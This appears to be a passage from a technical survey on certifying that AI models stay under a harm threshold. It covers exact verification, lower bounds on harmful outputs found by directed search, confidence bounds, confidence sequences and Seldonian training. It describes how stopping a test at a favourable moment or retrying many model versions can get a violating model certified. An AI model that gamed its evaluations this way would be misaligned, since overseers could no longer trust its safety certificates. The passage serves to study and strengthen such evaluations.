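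A smaller set of well-chosen inputs may not be enough either. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, study how many labelled examples it takes to prove that a learned circuit computes exactly the intended function. Some circuits need few, but a single unnecessary gate can make the number exponential in the size of the input. Tolerating a modest number of mistakes does not help. Fewer examples are needed if a fixed fraction of inputs may be wrong, but this can allow an enormous number of failures, since 0.2% of all 100-bit inputs is about 2.5 × 10^27 inputs.

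Melo and colleagues' more practical proposal is to run a judge on every output and replace each one it rejects with a harmless default. The unsafe rate is then zero by that judge's definition, without any sampling. In practice, the judge would probably be a trained classifier that misses some harmful responses. If 5% of a model's responses are harmful and the judge misses 4% of those, users still receive harmful responses 0.2% of the time. The developer would still have to estimate the judge's 4% miss rate from a sample.

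Gumbau Mezquita objects that the reply works only for one finite system at a time. By Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem, no algorithm can verify a property across all finite hardware configurations at once. This matters if a single proof has to cover every future version of a self-modifying system, but it doesn't prevent a developer from verifying one set of weights on one machine. The more relevant objection for that developer is that checking even one fixed finite system can be PSPACE-hard, and therefore at least as hard as any problem in NP.

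### Exact verification of small networks

The standard test case for exact methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft developed by the US Federal Aviation Administration. Its 45 neural networks each take five numbers describing the situation around the aircraft and score five possible manoeuvres. *UR4NNV* (2024) describes ten safety properties for them, each requiring the outputs for a certain region of inputs to stay within a safe set. According to *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023), each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. That makes 300 neurons and about 13,000 weights. A language model with three billion weights has more than 200,000 times as many.

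In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a statistical certification scheme for regulators. They credit Katz and colleagues with showing that exact solvers could verify an ACAS Xu network, but say such solvers become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons.

Many verifiers work with ranges instead of single inputs. Suppose an input x lies between 0 and 1, and a neuron computes 2x − 1 and replaces any negative result with zero. Its output must also lie between 0 and 1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for the final output that is valid for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. If the whole range is safe, the verifier has proved the region safe. If the range contains both safe and unsafe values, the verifier splits the region and repeats the calculation on each part, a method called *branch and bound*.

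*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) uses this method to bound probabilities. For example, suppose a first pass proves that regions containing 90% of the input probability are safe and regions containing 1% are unsafe, leaving 9% undecided. The unsafe rate must then be between 1% and 10%, and splitting the undecided regions narrows the range. These bounds hold with certainty. In a study of how robust ACAS Xu is to disturbed inputs, the program took 21 seconds on average, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier program.

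A failure rate can be much more informative than a yes-or-no verdict. One of the ten ACAS Xu properties fails on 34 of the 45 networks, and one counterexample per network is enough to show this. For one of those networks, *The #DNN-Verification Problem* also gives a lower bound of 2.35% on the share of inputs in the region that violate the property.

Computing the rate exactly is harder than bounding it. Levy and Perl report that exact counting took hours on the 300-neuron networks and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger ones. A statistical method took under 16 minutes and came within one percentage point of the exact answers. That may be accurate enough for many engineering purposes, but an error of one percentage point would be five times the 0.2% threshold.

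### A certain lower bound for a language model

Nazeri and colleagues get part of the way to a proof for language models by considering one prompt at a time. The possible responses to a prompt form a tree that starts from the empty response. Each branch adds one token, and multiplying the token probabilities along a path gives the probability that a response begins with that path's text.

The judge in this method labels partial responses as well as finished ones, and once it labels a partial response harmful, every continuation must count as harmful too. A list of banned words meets this condition because later text cannot delete a word. The condition fails if the judge changes its label to harmless when the model later retracts a harmful passage. When the condition holds, the search can stop at the first harmful point on a branch and count the full probability of reaching that point as harmful.

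Two such points on separate branches can never occur in the same response, so their probabilities add. If the search finds one with probability 0.0003 and another with probability 0.0001, the model's probability of a harmful response to this prompt is at least 0.0004. Exploring more of the tree can only raise this lower bound. The bound needs no confidence level because the search takes the probabilities directly from the model instead of estimating them from how often harmful responses appear in a sample.

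The lower bound is valid however the search chooses its branches. Nazeri and colleagues use a heuristic that favours fairly likely partial responses whose internal representations in the model resemble those of harmful answers. If the heuristic works badly, the search finds less and the bound is smaller but still valid.

The same tree could in principle give an upper bound. To prove that the probability of harm is at most 0.2%, the search would have to find safe responses with a total probability of at least 99.8%. A response that begins harmlessly can turn harmful later, so the search would have to follow each one to its end. Suppose the model chooses between two equally likely tokens at each of 128 steps. Every complete response then has probability 2^−128, and the search would need about 3.4 × 10^38 safe ones. A model that nearly always gives the same short refusal would be much easier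 to check, because a few complete responses could account for most of the probability. The search of Nazeri and colleagues looks for harmful branches and leaves the rest of the probability unexamined, so it gives no upper bound.

They tested the method on four combinations of model and request, each at ten sampling settings. For comparison, they sampled responses in the ordinary way with the same budget of 1,000 generated tokens and computed a 95% upper confidence bound.

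| Model and request | Certain lower bound | Upper confidence bound from sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, ingredients of an explosive | 0 to 3.1 × 10^−14 | 25% to 28% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ingredients of an explosive | 3.7 × 10^−19 to 6.0 × 10^−7 | 3.8% to 5.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi | 3.6 × 10^−28 to 4.3 × 10^−8 | 9.2% to 9.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, robbing a bank | 5.8 × 10^−10 to 1.3 × 10^−6 | 8.6% to 11.9% |

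The other three tests gave results similar to the one with Llama and the explosive. Ordinary sampling found nothing harmful, while the directed search found harmful outputs at every setting except the two least random ones for Phi-4. Each experiment took about an hour on one H100, a processor commonly used for AI.

The upper bounds are high mainly because 1,000 tokens allow very few responses. The upper bounds for Phi-4 correspond to only 11 to 13 responses. With 2,000 harmless responses, the upper bound would fall to about 0.18%, still more than a thousand times the highest lower bound in the table, and the true probability could be anywhere between the two. All the lower bounds are far below the 0.2% threshold, so none shows that a model violates it.

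### What the proof is about

For the explosives and Wi-Fi requests, the judge was a list of three terms, so the only certain conclusion is that the model sometimes writes one of them. The judge would classify a refusal containing one of the terms as harmful and a dangerous answer containing none as safe. Every formal proof depends on its definition of harm in this way. This is less of a problem for ACAS Xu because its safety properties concern a few measurable quantities and a choice among five manoeuvres.

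Harm from conversation is much harder to define. Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* that people disagree about what the target of alignment should be, that their wishes and the consequences of an action are hard to know, and that the target changes over time. In one of his examples, an AI system helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction, which is harmless as far as anyone knows. If a pathogen that relies on a similar interaction later emerges, that help could become dangerous. An earlier proof of safety would still be mathematically correct, but its definition of harm would be out of date.

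A proof about the average also needs the distribution of prompts. Boetius and colleagues assume that the user of their method supplies one, but for an assistant it is unknown. The developer could avoid needing it by proving that the probability of harm is at most 0.2% for every possible prompt, since the average would then be at most 0.2% whatever users sent. This is a much stricter condition than the constraint. A model that causes harm half the time on a prompt that one user in a billion sends could easily meet the constraint, but it would not meet this condition. Without such a proof, the developer has to estimate the distribution from past conversations, which again requires sampling.

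## Upper confidence bounds on the average harm

To keep the probability of certifying a violating model within δ, an evaluator can compute an upper confidence bound U from the sample and certify the model only if U ≤ τ. Whatever the true expected harm μ is, the bound must satisfy

P(U ≥ μ) ≥ 1 − δ

A model that violates the safety threshold τ has an average harm μ above τ. The evaluator can certify it only if the upper confidence bound U is at or below τ. U would then be below μ, which happens with probability at most δ.

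The value of U depends heavily on the method. For 2,000 harmless responses and δ = 5%, Hoeffding's inequality gives 2.7%, the empirical Bernstein bound gives 0.43% and the Clopper–Pearson bound gives 0.15%. A newer method based on betting can also reach 0.15%. Student's t gives zero, even though 2,000 harmless responses cannot rule out rare harm. So with a threshold of 0.2%, the same data can certify the assistant under some valid methods but not others.

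### What the probability refers to

The probability in the formula comes from the sample. μ is a fixed number as long as the model and the distribution of prompts stay the same. The prompts the evaluator draws and the words the model generates vary from one test to the next, so U varies too.

A model with a true unsafe rate of 0.3%, for example, produces no failures in about 0.25% of tests with 2,000 prompts. In those tests the Clopper–Pearson bound is 0.15%, and the evaluator wrongly certifies the model. The error probability δ limits how often this happens. δ is not the probability that a model that passed is unsafe, which also depends on which models developers submit.

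A bound can be too low without causing a wrong certification. If the true rate is 0.18% and U is 0.15%, the bound has failed, but the model still meets a threshold of 0.2%. Wrong certifications are therefore at most as common as failures of the bound.

### Hoeffding's inequality

Write c̄ for the mean of the n observed costs. If the draws are independent and every cost lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

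μ ≤ c̄ + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

Harms with a different known maximum can be rescaled to this range, but the Bahadur–Savage theorem rules out a useful bound for harms with no known maximum.

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, set out the proof in a form that also leads to their own method. Pick a positive number s and compute exp(s(μ − c) − s²/8) for each cost c. Hoeffding proved that this quantity averages at most 1, whatever the distribution of costs between 0 and 1. Because the draws are independent, the product of all n such quantities also averages at most 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 1/δ with probability at most δ, since otherwise its average would be higher. (This is Markov's inequality.) So with probability at least 1 − δ the product stays below 1/δ, and taking logarithms gives

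μ < c̄ + ln(1/δ)/(sn) + s/8

The right-hand side is smallest when s = √(8 ln(1/δ)/n), which produces Hoeffding's formula.

In the running example c̄ = 0, so the bound is √(2.996/4000), or 2.7%. The bound is this high because the term s²/8 allows for the largest possible variance of costs between 0 and 1, which is 1/4 and occurs when half of all responses are harmful. At an unsafe rate of 0.2% the variance is only about 0.002, but Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use this smaller value. To certify a threshold of 0.2% with the inequality, the evaluator would need 374,467 harmless responses in a row, about 250 times the minimum of 1,497. Halving the threshold would quadruple the number of responses needed.

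### The empirical Bernstein bound

If the evaluator knew the true variance σ² of the costs, she could use Bennett's inequality:

μ ≤ c̄ + √(2σ² ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3n)

This is much tighter than Hoeffding's when σ² is small. She doesn't know σ², so Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, put the sample variance V in its place and enlarged the last term to compensate:

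μ ≤ c̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(n − 1))

The assumptions are the same as Hoeffding's. Maurer and Pontil's proof combines Bennett's inequality with a bound on the standard deviation, σ ≤ √V + √(2 ln(2/δ)/(n − 1)). Each fails with probability at most δ/2, so the probability that at least one fails is at most δ. Splitting δ in this way is why the formula has ln(2/δ) where Hoeffding's has ln(1/δ). *Sharp Matrix Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2024) reports that the split lengthens the interval by about 11% in large samples at δ = 5%, and removes most of that increase.

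When all 2,000 costs are zero, V is zero and only the last term remains: 7 × 3.689/(3 × 1,999), or 0.43%. About six-sevenths of that comes from the allowance for σ, which is needed because a sample with no variation may have come from a distribution that has some. It would take 4,305 harmless responses to bring the bound down to 0.2%.

### Clopper–Pearson and the rule of three

If every cost is 0 or 1, the evaluator can calculate the probability of each result exactly. The number of failures in n independent draws follows a binomial distribution. When she observes k failures, the Clopper–Pearson bound is the U that solves

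Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ (n choose j) Uʲ (1 − U)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ

The left-hand side is the probability of k or fewer failures if the unsafe rate is U. At any higher rate, that probability is below δ, so the evaluator rules those rates out.

When k = 0, only one term is left, so (1 − U)ⁿ = δ and U = 1 − δ^(1/n). For 2,000 prompts, U is 1 − 0.05^(1/2000), or 0.15%, so she can certify the assistant.

For small U, taking logarithms gives U ≈ 2.996/n at δ = 5%, which rounds to 3/n, the rule of three. The exact bound is always slightly lower, so the rule is conservative. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients and credited it to Hanley.

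The numerator depends on δ and the number of failures. At δ = 1% with no failures it is 4.6, which gives a bound of 0.23% for 2,000 responses, too high to certify. At δ = 5% it is 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three. With no failures, it rises from 3 to 3.7 if the evaluator divides the 5% equally between an upper and a lower bound. Nazeri and colleagues use this two-sided form, so their bound for 2,000 harmless responses is 0.18% instead of 0.15%. An evaluator who only wants to know whether harm is low enough doesn't need the lower bound and can use all of δ for the upper one.

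*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, applies the one-sided rule to its own evaluator. The evaluator made no false detections in 20 cases where there was nothing to detect. The upper limit on its false-detection rate is therefore 13.9%, below the preset tolerance of 20%, so the protocol records the result as "safety confirmed". Twenty cases are enough only because the tolerance is a hundred times larger than 0.2%.

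Some researchers carry out the same calculation as a hypothesis test. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) examines settings that make a reasoning model stop thinking early. It assumes each setting is unsafe and computes the probability of observing so few losses if the risk were exactly at the limit. This test always gives the same result as the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, so it certifies the assistant too.

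### Student's t

The textbook bound for a mean is

U = c̄ + t × s/√n

where s is now the sample standard deviation and t is a multiplier, about 1.65 for 2,000 observations at δ = 5%. The formula is exact if the costs follow a normal distribution. Otherwise it relies on the sample mean being roughly normal, which is a poor approximation when nearly all the costs are zero and a few are 1.

If all 2,000 responses are harmless, s and U are both zero, which would let the evaluator certify any threshold. A model whose true rate of harmful responses is 0.05% produces such a sample 37% of the time, so the supposed 95% bound is too low in 37% of its tests.

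The error also affects tests against a threshold of 0.2%. One failure in 2,000 gives U = 0.13%, so the t method passes samples with zero or one failure. A model barely above the threshold then passes about 9.1% of the time, nearly twice the allowed 5%.

### Betting against a mean

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas start from the idea that a gambler who makes a lot of money by repeatedly betting against a claim has good reason to reject it.

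To test whether the expected harm could be as high as m, the evaluator starts with an imaginary $1 and bets that costs will turn out lower than m. After each response with cost c, she multiplies her wealth by

1 + λ(m − c)

where λ is her stake. She may change the stake from one response to the next, but she must set it before she sees the response. It can be at most 1/(1 − m), so that even a cost of 1 cannot push her into debt. If the true mean is m, the multiplier averages exactly 1 and the game is fair. If the true mean is higher, she loses on average. In either case her chance of turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. So at δ = 5% she rejects every m for which her wealth reaches $20, and the upper bound is the point where the rejected values begin. Costs have to lie between 0 and 1, as for Hoeffding, but they need not be only 0 or 1.

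Suppose she always stakes the maximum. Each harmless response then multiplies her wealth by 1 + m/(1 − m) = 1/(1 − m), so after n harmless responses she has 1/(1 − m)ⁿ dollars. This is at least 1/δ exactly when (1 − m)ⁿ ≤ δ, which is the Clopper–Pearson condition for zero failures, so the bound is again 0.15%. If she bet against m = 0.2%, she would pass $20 on the 1,497th prompt and finish with about $55.

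The maximum stake is reckless, though, because a single harmful response permanently reduces her wealth to zero. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas suggest limiting the stake to a half or three-quarters of the maximum. With a half stake, one harmful response halves her wealth, and at m = 0.2% she needs about 692 harmless ones to win the money back. In the running example, a constant half stake gives an upper bound of 0.30%, which is too high, and a constant three-quarters stake gives 0.1995%, which is just low enough.

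She cannot choose the stake after seeing the results. If she plans for no failures and one occurs, she has to accept the loss.

### Comparing the bounds

| Method | Assumption about costs | Upper bound | Certifies 0.2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Between 0 and 1 | 2.7% | No |
| Empirical Bernstein | Between 0 and 1 | 0.43% | No |
| Betting, half stake | Between 0 and 1 | 0.30% | No |
| Betting, maximum stake | Between 0 and 1 | 0.15% | Yes |
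| Clopper–Pearson | Exactly 0 or 1 | 0.15% | Yes |
| Student's t | Normal, or a sample mean close to normal | 0% | Yes, but not validly |

Clopper–Pearson is the natural choice when the judge only sorts responses into safe and unsafe, but it doesn't apply when the judge grades harm on a scale. Suppose 2,000 harm scores between 0 and 1 have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.10. Hoeffding gives an upper bound of 0.127, empirical Bernstein 0.110 and Student's t 0.104. The t bound may be reasonable here if the scores have no long tail, but its coverage isn't guaranteed at any fixed sample size.

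The empirical Bernstein bound is tighter than Hoeffding's only when the sample variance is small enough. For 2,000 harm values at δ = 5%, the variance must be below about 0.144, which for values of 0 or 1 means an observed unsafe rate under about 17% (or over 83%). Most safety thresholds are far below 17%.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared three of the methods on language models doing tasks such as extracting names from text and answering factual questions. The models could decline to answer when a confidence score was low, and each method searched for a cut-off that kept the error rate among the remaining answers within a target. At strict targets, Hoeffding certified 51 of the 716 configurations, empirical Bernstein 72 and betting 80. In many of the others, the model's error rate was so far above the target that no method could certify them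 unless the model declined a large share of questions. At looser targets, Hoeffding sometimes did better than empirical Bernstein, as the variance condition predicts.

Bounds that hold for every distribution usually fail less often than their error limit permits. Kuchibhotla and Zheng (2020), in *Near-Optimal Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Variables*, simulated values of 0 or 1 with a mean of 1/4 and allowed a 5% error. Hoeffding's bound failed about 0.2% of the time, and Bernstein's bound, given the true variance, failed about 0.6% of the time. Bentkus's sharper bound failed 1.4% of the time. The bounds are therefore wider than necessary, and evaluators need extra prompts to compensate.

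### Failing a safe model

The *power* of the test is the probability that a compliant model passes. It depends on how far the model's expected harm is below the threshold, and a small δ does not guarantee high power.

With 2,000 prompts, a single failure gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 0.24%, which exceeds the 0.2% threshold, so a model passes only if it has no failures. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% complies with the threshold, but its probability of having no failures is only 0.999^2000, or 13.5%, so it will usually fail the test.

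Failing the test is not good evidence that a model violates the threshold. Kaur points out that a single harmful output can even count in a model's favour, if a worse model would have produced more. One harmful output in 2,000 prompts is 3.7 times as likely from a model with a harm rate of 0.1% as from one with a rate of 0.2%, but the model is still not certified. This is because the test is deliberately one-sided and treats a model as unsafe until the sample provides enough evidence otherwise.

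To pass good models more often, the evaluator has to collect enough prompts to allow some failures. The table shows how many prompts she needs for a threshold of 0.2% at δ = 5%, with the larger numbers rounded.

| Failures allowed | Prompts needed | Model at 0.1% passes | Model at 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,497 | 22% | 47% |
| 1 | 2,370 | 31% | 67% |
| 4 | 4,575 | 52% | 92% |
| 12 | 9,720 | 82% | over 99% |
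| 17 | 12,750 | 90% | over 99% |

A test that passes the 0.1% model about four times out of five needs nearly five times as many prompts as the running example. Most of the extra prompts are needed to distinguish 0.1% from 0.2%. A developer can use fewer prompts by building a safer model, since a model at 0.05% would pass 92% of the time with less than half as many prompts as this larger test.

Adding a few prompts can lower a good model's chance of passing. Between 1,497 and roughly 2,370 prompts, the evaluator can't allow any failures, so each extra prompt adds another chance to fail. The 0.1% model passes 22% of the time with 1,497 prompts but 13.5% with 2,000. The larger sample also reduces the chance that a model barely above the threshold passes, from 5% to 1.8%. An evaluator who accepts δ = 5% should therefore choose a sample size at which the number of allowed failures has just increased.

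### Stopping at a good moment

Evaluators rarely know in advance how safe a model is, so they may want to test in stages. Suppose an evaluator runs 1,497 prompts and finds one failure. She continues to about 2,370 prompts, where one failure is acceptable. If she has found two by then, she continues to about 3,150, where two are acceptable, and so on. She computes a correct 95% Clopper–Pearson bound at each stage.

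A model barely above the threshold now has several chances to pass. Its probability of passing is 5% at the first stage, about 7.6% by the second, 9.4% by the third and 12% by the fifth. The stages share most of their prompts, so the total grows by less than 5 percentage points per stage, but it keeps growing. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which develops reliability certificates for systems of AI agents, warns that stopping this way inflates the error of a fixed-sample interval without bound. An evaluator who kept testing for long enough would almost always reach a stage at which such a model passes.

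Each of the evaluator's bounds is valid for a sample size fixed in advance, but her final sample size depends on the results. She stops when they look good, so they are more likely to look good at that moment than at a typical one. Stopping early after a bad result does not raise the chance of a wrong certificate, as long as she then fails the model and does not start again.

Testing several versions of a model and keeping one that passes has a similar effect. If a developer tests ten versions, each on a fresh sample, and all are barely above the threshold, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* avoids this by testing its candidate settings in a fixed order, from most cautious to most aggressive, and stopping at the first failure. An unsafe setting can then pass only if the first unsafe one in the order passes, which has a probability of at most δ.

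### Confidence sequences

An evaluator who wants to look at the results as they arrive needs a bound that is valid at all sample sizes at once. A *confidence sequence* is a series of bounds U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on with

P(Uₙ ≥ μ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

A single δ covers the whole series, so she can stop whenever she likes, for any reason, and her bound at that point is still valid.

One way to build such a series is to divide δ among the planned looks. With five looks at 1% each, the total probability of error is at most 5%, but a model with no failures needs 2,301 prompts to pass instead of 1,497. Kuchibhotla and Zheng use a more refined version that divides δ over an infinite sequence of sample sizes.

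Betting needs no division because of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939. If a gambler's wealth starts at $1, never becomes negative and is not expected to grow at any step, the probability of its *ever* reaching 1/δ dollars is at most δ. With δ = 5%, the target is $20. If she stops playing as soon as she has $20, her expected final wealth is still at most $1, because choosing when to stop cannot improve her prospects in a fair or unfavourable game. But if she reached $20 more than 5% of the time, her expected final wealth would be more than $1. Markov's inequality, which Hoeffding's proof relies on, covers only the wealth at one chosen moment.

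The evaluator can therefore recalculate her wealth after every response and certify the model as soon as she reaches $20 against m = 0.2%. With a half stake and no failures, this takes 2,992 prompts. That is twice the fixed-sample minimum, but a failure only delays the certificate. If she continues as long as necessary, a model at 0.05% passes after about 4,580 prompts on average, and a model at 0.1% after about 9,750. A violating model has at most a 5% chance of passing, however long she continues.

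The half stake is the best constant stake for a model whose true rate is half the threshold. A higher stake would certify a much safer model sooner. A poorly chosen stake makes the evaluation take longer, but it never makes the certificate invalid.

Bayesian statisticians hold that looking at the data needs no correction. They begin with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible unsafe rates, and update it with the results to get a *posterior*. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) adopts this approach for evaluating language models because the posterior depends only on the prior and the data, not on why the evaluator stopped. The posterior gives the probability of each unsafe rate for someone who accepts the prior, but it doesn't limit how often a particular violating model passes. A developer can still make such a model pass more often by stopping at a favourable moment. A regulator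 who wants a limit that holds regardless of the prior needs a confidence sequence or a fixed sample size.

### Uses on AI systems

Much of the recent work on language models uses confidence sequences to save money. *CELEUS* (2026) estimates a model's average score on a large pool of test questions. A cheaper model predicts the score on every question, and the evaluator then checks mainly the questions where the prediction seems least reliable. The method corrects for this uneven selection and uses a betting method to build its confidence interval. It reached the desired precision with 54–62% fewer evaluated questions than the methods it was compared with. However, Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better than choosing them adaptively.

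These savings may not carry over to very low unsafe rates. *CELEUS* adds a Hoeffding-type allowance for the difference between the pool and the wider population. If the pool has 100,000 prompts and the allowance is assigned half of a 5% error probability, the allowance alone is 0.47 percentage points, more than twice a threshold of 0.2%.

In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) use betting to decide whether to certify, the decision this section began with. Their method, Dejavu, is for controllers trained in simulation, such as those for robots. A controller that is safe in the simulator may be unsafe in reality, and trying it out there could do harm. So Dejavu leaves an older, safe controller in charge and records its actions and the cost of each step. It then gives more weight to runs in which the new controller would have been more likely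 to take the same actions. The weighted average estimates the new controller's cost in reality before it has acted there.

Dejavu computes a betting bound on this cost and checks it again as more runs come in. It deploys the new controller when the bound, plus a small allowance for costs beyond the recorded period, is within the limit. A poor simulator produces candidates that need more data to pass, but does not weaken the guarantee.

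Tangri and Calliess also wanted the guarantee to cover every future update. If each test had a 5% error probability, the sum would reach 100% after 20 tests. The simplest version of their scheme divides a total error probability among the tests in shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. With a total of 5%, the first test gets 2.5% and the second 0.83%. Dejavu improves on this by passing a successful test's share on to later tests. The probability that it ever deploys an unsafe controller is at most the chosen total.

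The guarantee requires a known maximum weight. If the new controller behaves very differently from the old one, some runs would need weights above the maximum. Cutting those weights makes the new controller look safer than it is, and the betting bound does not correct for that. Dejavu therefore keeps new controllers close to the old one during training and can estimate how much weight the cut removes.

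Ville's inequality can also help monitor a system already in use. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, track a number that should not rise on average while a system operates safely. The monitor bets that the number is rising and sounds an alarm when its wealth reaches 1/δ. When they connected the monitor to an automatic intervention on a robot controlled by a learned model, unsafe runs became less common, and the extra computation took 0.43 milliseconds per step. Here δ limits false alarms, so the guarantee does not cover how many real failures the monitor misses.

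All of these bounds can fail if the responses are not independent. Suppose there is a 0.3% chance that a faulty configuration makes every response in a test harmful, and that otherwise all of them are harmless. Each response has an unsafe rate of 0.3%, but the assistant passes with no failures 99.7% of the time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* uses perfectly dependent outcomes to show that betting requires the average harm of each response to stay at μ given everything observed so far. This example violates that requirement because after the first harmless response, the evaluator could predict that all the others would be harmless.

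## Training methods that return a model only if it passes a statistical test

As the last step of training, a developer can compare an upper confidence bound on the model's expected harm with the threshold. Training returns the model if it passes and no model otherwise. If the bound is valid, the probability of returning a model that violates the threshold is at most δ, however badly training went.

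Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) proposed this approach in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. They call a training method with such a guarantee *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* whose forecasts of history are only probable. Chittepu and colleagues later applied the idea to language models. The guarantee covers only the model returned by a single run of the method, not the intermediate models from training, and it weakens quickly if the developer keeps retrying.

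### What the user specifies

The user of a Seldonian method supplies an error probability δ and a function g that is positive when a model behaves unacceptably. To limit expected harm, the user sets g = μ − τ. If D is the dataset and a(D) is the model that method a returns after training on D, the method has to satisfy

P(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

As with a confidence bound, the probability describes the method. If developers drew many datasets and ran a method with δ = 5% once on each, at most about 5% of the runs would return a violating model.

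A common alternative is to subtract a penalty for bad behaviour from the training objective, but the user then has to choose the size of the penalty. An earlier version of the paper, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), gives a simulated example in which a program predicts job applicants' aptitude from their résumés. The user wants the average prediction errors for two groups of applicants to differ by no more than 0.1. A penalty weight of about 4.9 achieves this on average. Halving the weight leaves a larger gap, and doubling it makes the predictions needlessly inaccurate. The researchers found this weight by running the program on far more data than a user would have. With a Seldonian method, the user specifies the limit of 0.1 instead of a penalty weight, and can understand that limit without analysing any data.

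### Why the data have to be split

Most Seldonian methods follow the same steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to train a single candidate model, aiming for one that performs well and is likely to pass the test.
3. Run the candidate on the second part and compute an upper confidence bound U on its expected harm.
4. Return the candidate if U ≤ τ. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

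Testing the candidate on its training data would bias the result. In the extreme case, a model could learn to refuse 2,000 particular prompts and then produce no harmful responses when tested on them, whatever its unsafe rate on other prompts.

The bias doesn't require memorising. Suppose a developer has 1,000 models, each with an unsafe rate of 0.3%, and tests each on 2,000 prompts. Each model has about a 0.25% chance of producing no harmful responses. If the models fail independently, there is a 91% chance that at least one produces none, and a developer who picks the model with the best result would then wrongly certify it as meeting a 0.2% threshold. In general, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* shows that the error probability can be as large as δ times the number of models the method could choose from, up to a maximum of 100%. A network with billions of adjustable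 weights has so many possible settings that this limit is useless.

Splitting the data solves the problem because the developer settles on one candidate before using the second part. The test prompts have no influence on which candidate is chosen, so an ordinary confidence bound is valid for it, but the developer cannot use those prompts for training.

### When no model passes

A Seldonian method returns "No Solution Found" when the candidate model is unsafe, or when it is safe but the test has too little data to show it. A method that always returned "No Solution Found" would meet the formal condition but be useless, so designers also try to make that result rare.

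Returning no model is only safe if the developer has a safe alternative. In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues simulated a person with type 1 diabetes whose insulin doses before meals followed an initial treatment policy. Their method could replace that policy only if its test gave enough confidence that the new one would not make low blood sugar more common. In 200 simulated trials, the method found improvements with one to five months of data and never returned a policy that made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm often did, even though its objective penalized low blood sugar.

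The most recent version of a system is not always safe to keep. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) studied agents that repeatedly propose edits to a program and use tests to choose between the edits and the current version. In 25 cases, the current program and both proposed edits each failed at least one test. Keeping the current program left an unsafe one in place in 14 of those cases and an otherwise incorrect one in the other 11. Reverting to the original program gave a correct one in all 25. The 14 unsafe cases came from only three lines of descent, so they are weaker evidence than 14 independent failures would be.

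A developer could also restrict a model that fails instead of discarding it. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) does this by rejecting some of the model's proposed actions, and points out that a Seldonian method can certify or refuse its own solution but cannot make someone else's unsafe model safe. Its guarantee is weaker in one respect, because it limits only the expected risk across repeated uses of the procedure. Suppose nine out of ten deployments had an unsafe rate of 0.1% and the tenth had a rate of 1.1%. The average would be 0.2%, which meets a limit of 0.2% on expected risk. But 10% of the deployed models would exceed that limit, and a Seldonian method with δ = 5% may return such a model at most 5% of the time.

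### Exact and approximate guarantees

Thomas and colleagues call a method *Seldonian* only if its bounds are valid under the assumptions made about the data. A method is *quasi-Seldonian* if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as that a sample mean is exactly normally distributed. Hoeffding's inequality gives a Seldonian guarantee when costs have a known range, and Student's t usually gives a quasi-Seldonian one.

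The case for the approximate version is that exact bounds can require an impractical amount of data. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* adds that medical researchers routinely use the same approximations, including in high-risk studies, and says designers should state their assumptions clearly. The paper uses quasi-Seldonian methods to predict the grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from their entrance exams. Standard methods overestimated men's grades and underestimated women's, whereas the quasi-Seldonian methods kept the difference in average error between men and women within 0.05 with "approximately 95% probability".

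If a judge only labels responses safe or unsafe, there is little reason to accept the approximation, because the Clopper–Pearson bound is exact. The choice is harder for the continuous costs that a learned cost model produces.

### High-Confidence Safe RLHF

Chittepu and colleagues combined the Seldonian steps with Safe RLHF and called the result High-Confidence Safe RLHF, or HC-RLHF. It keeps Safe RLHF's separate reward and cost models and uses a threshold τ that is zero or negative.

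Training uses a deliberately pessimistic constraint. Safe RLHF requires the average cost c̄ of recent responses to be at most τ, but HC-RLHF requires

c̄ + K × s ≤ τ

where s is the standard deviation of the costs and K is a safety margin:

K = 4 × t_B/√B + 2 × t_n/√n

B is the number of responses in a training batch, n is the number in the safety test, and t_B and t_n are the multipliers from Student's t for those sample sizes. The first term allows for noise in each batch, and the second accounts in advance for the allowance the safety test will add. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 by experiment. They are larger than 1 because training compares many versions of the model on the same data, which makes the costs look lower than they are.

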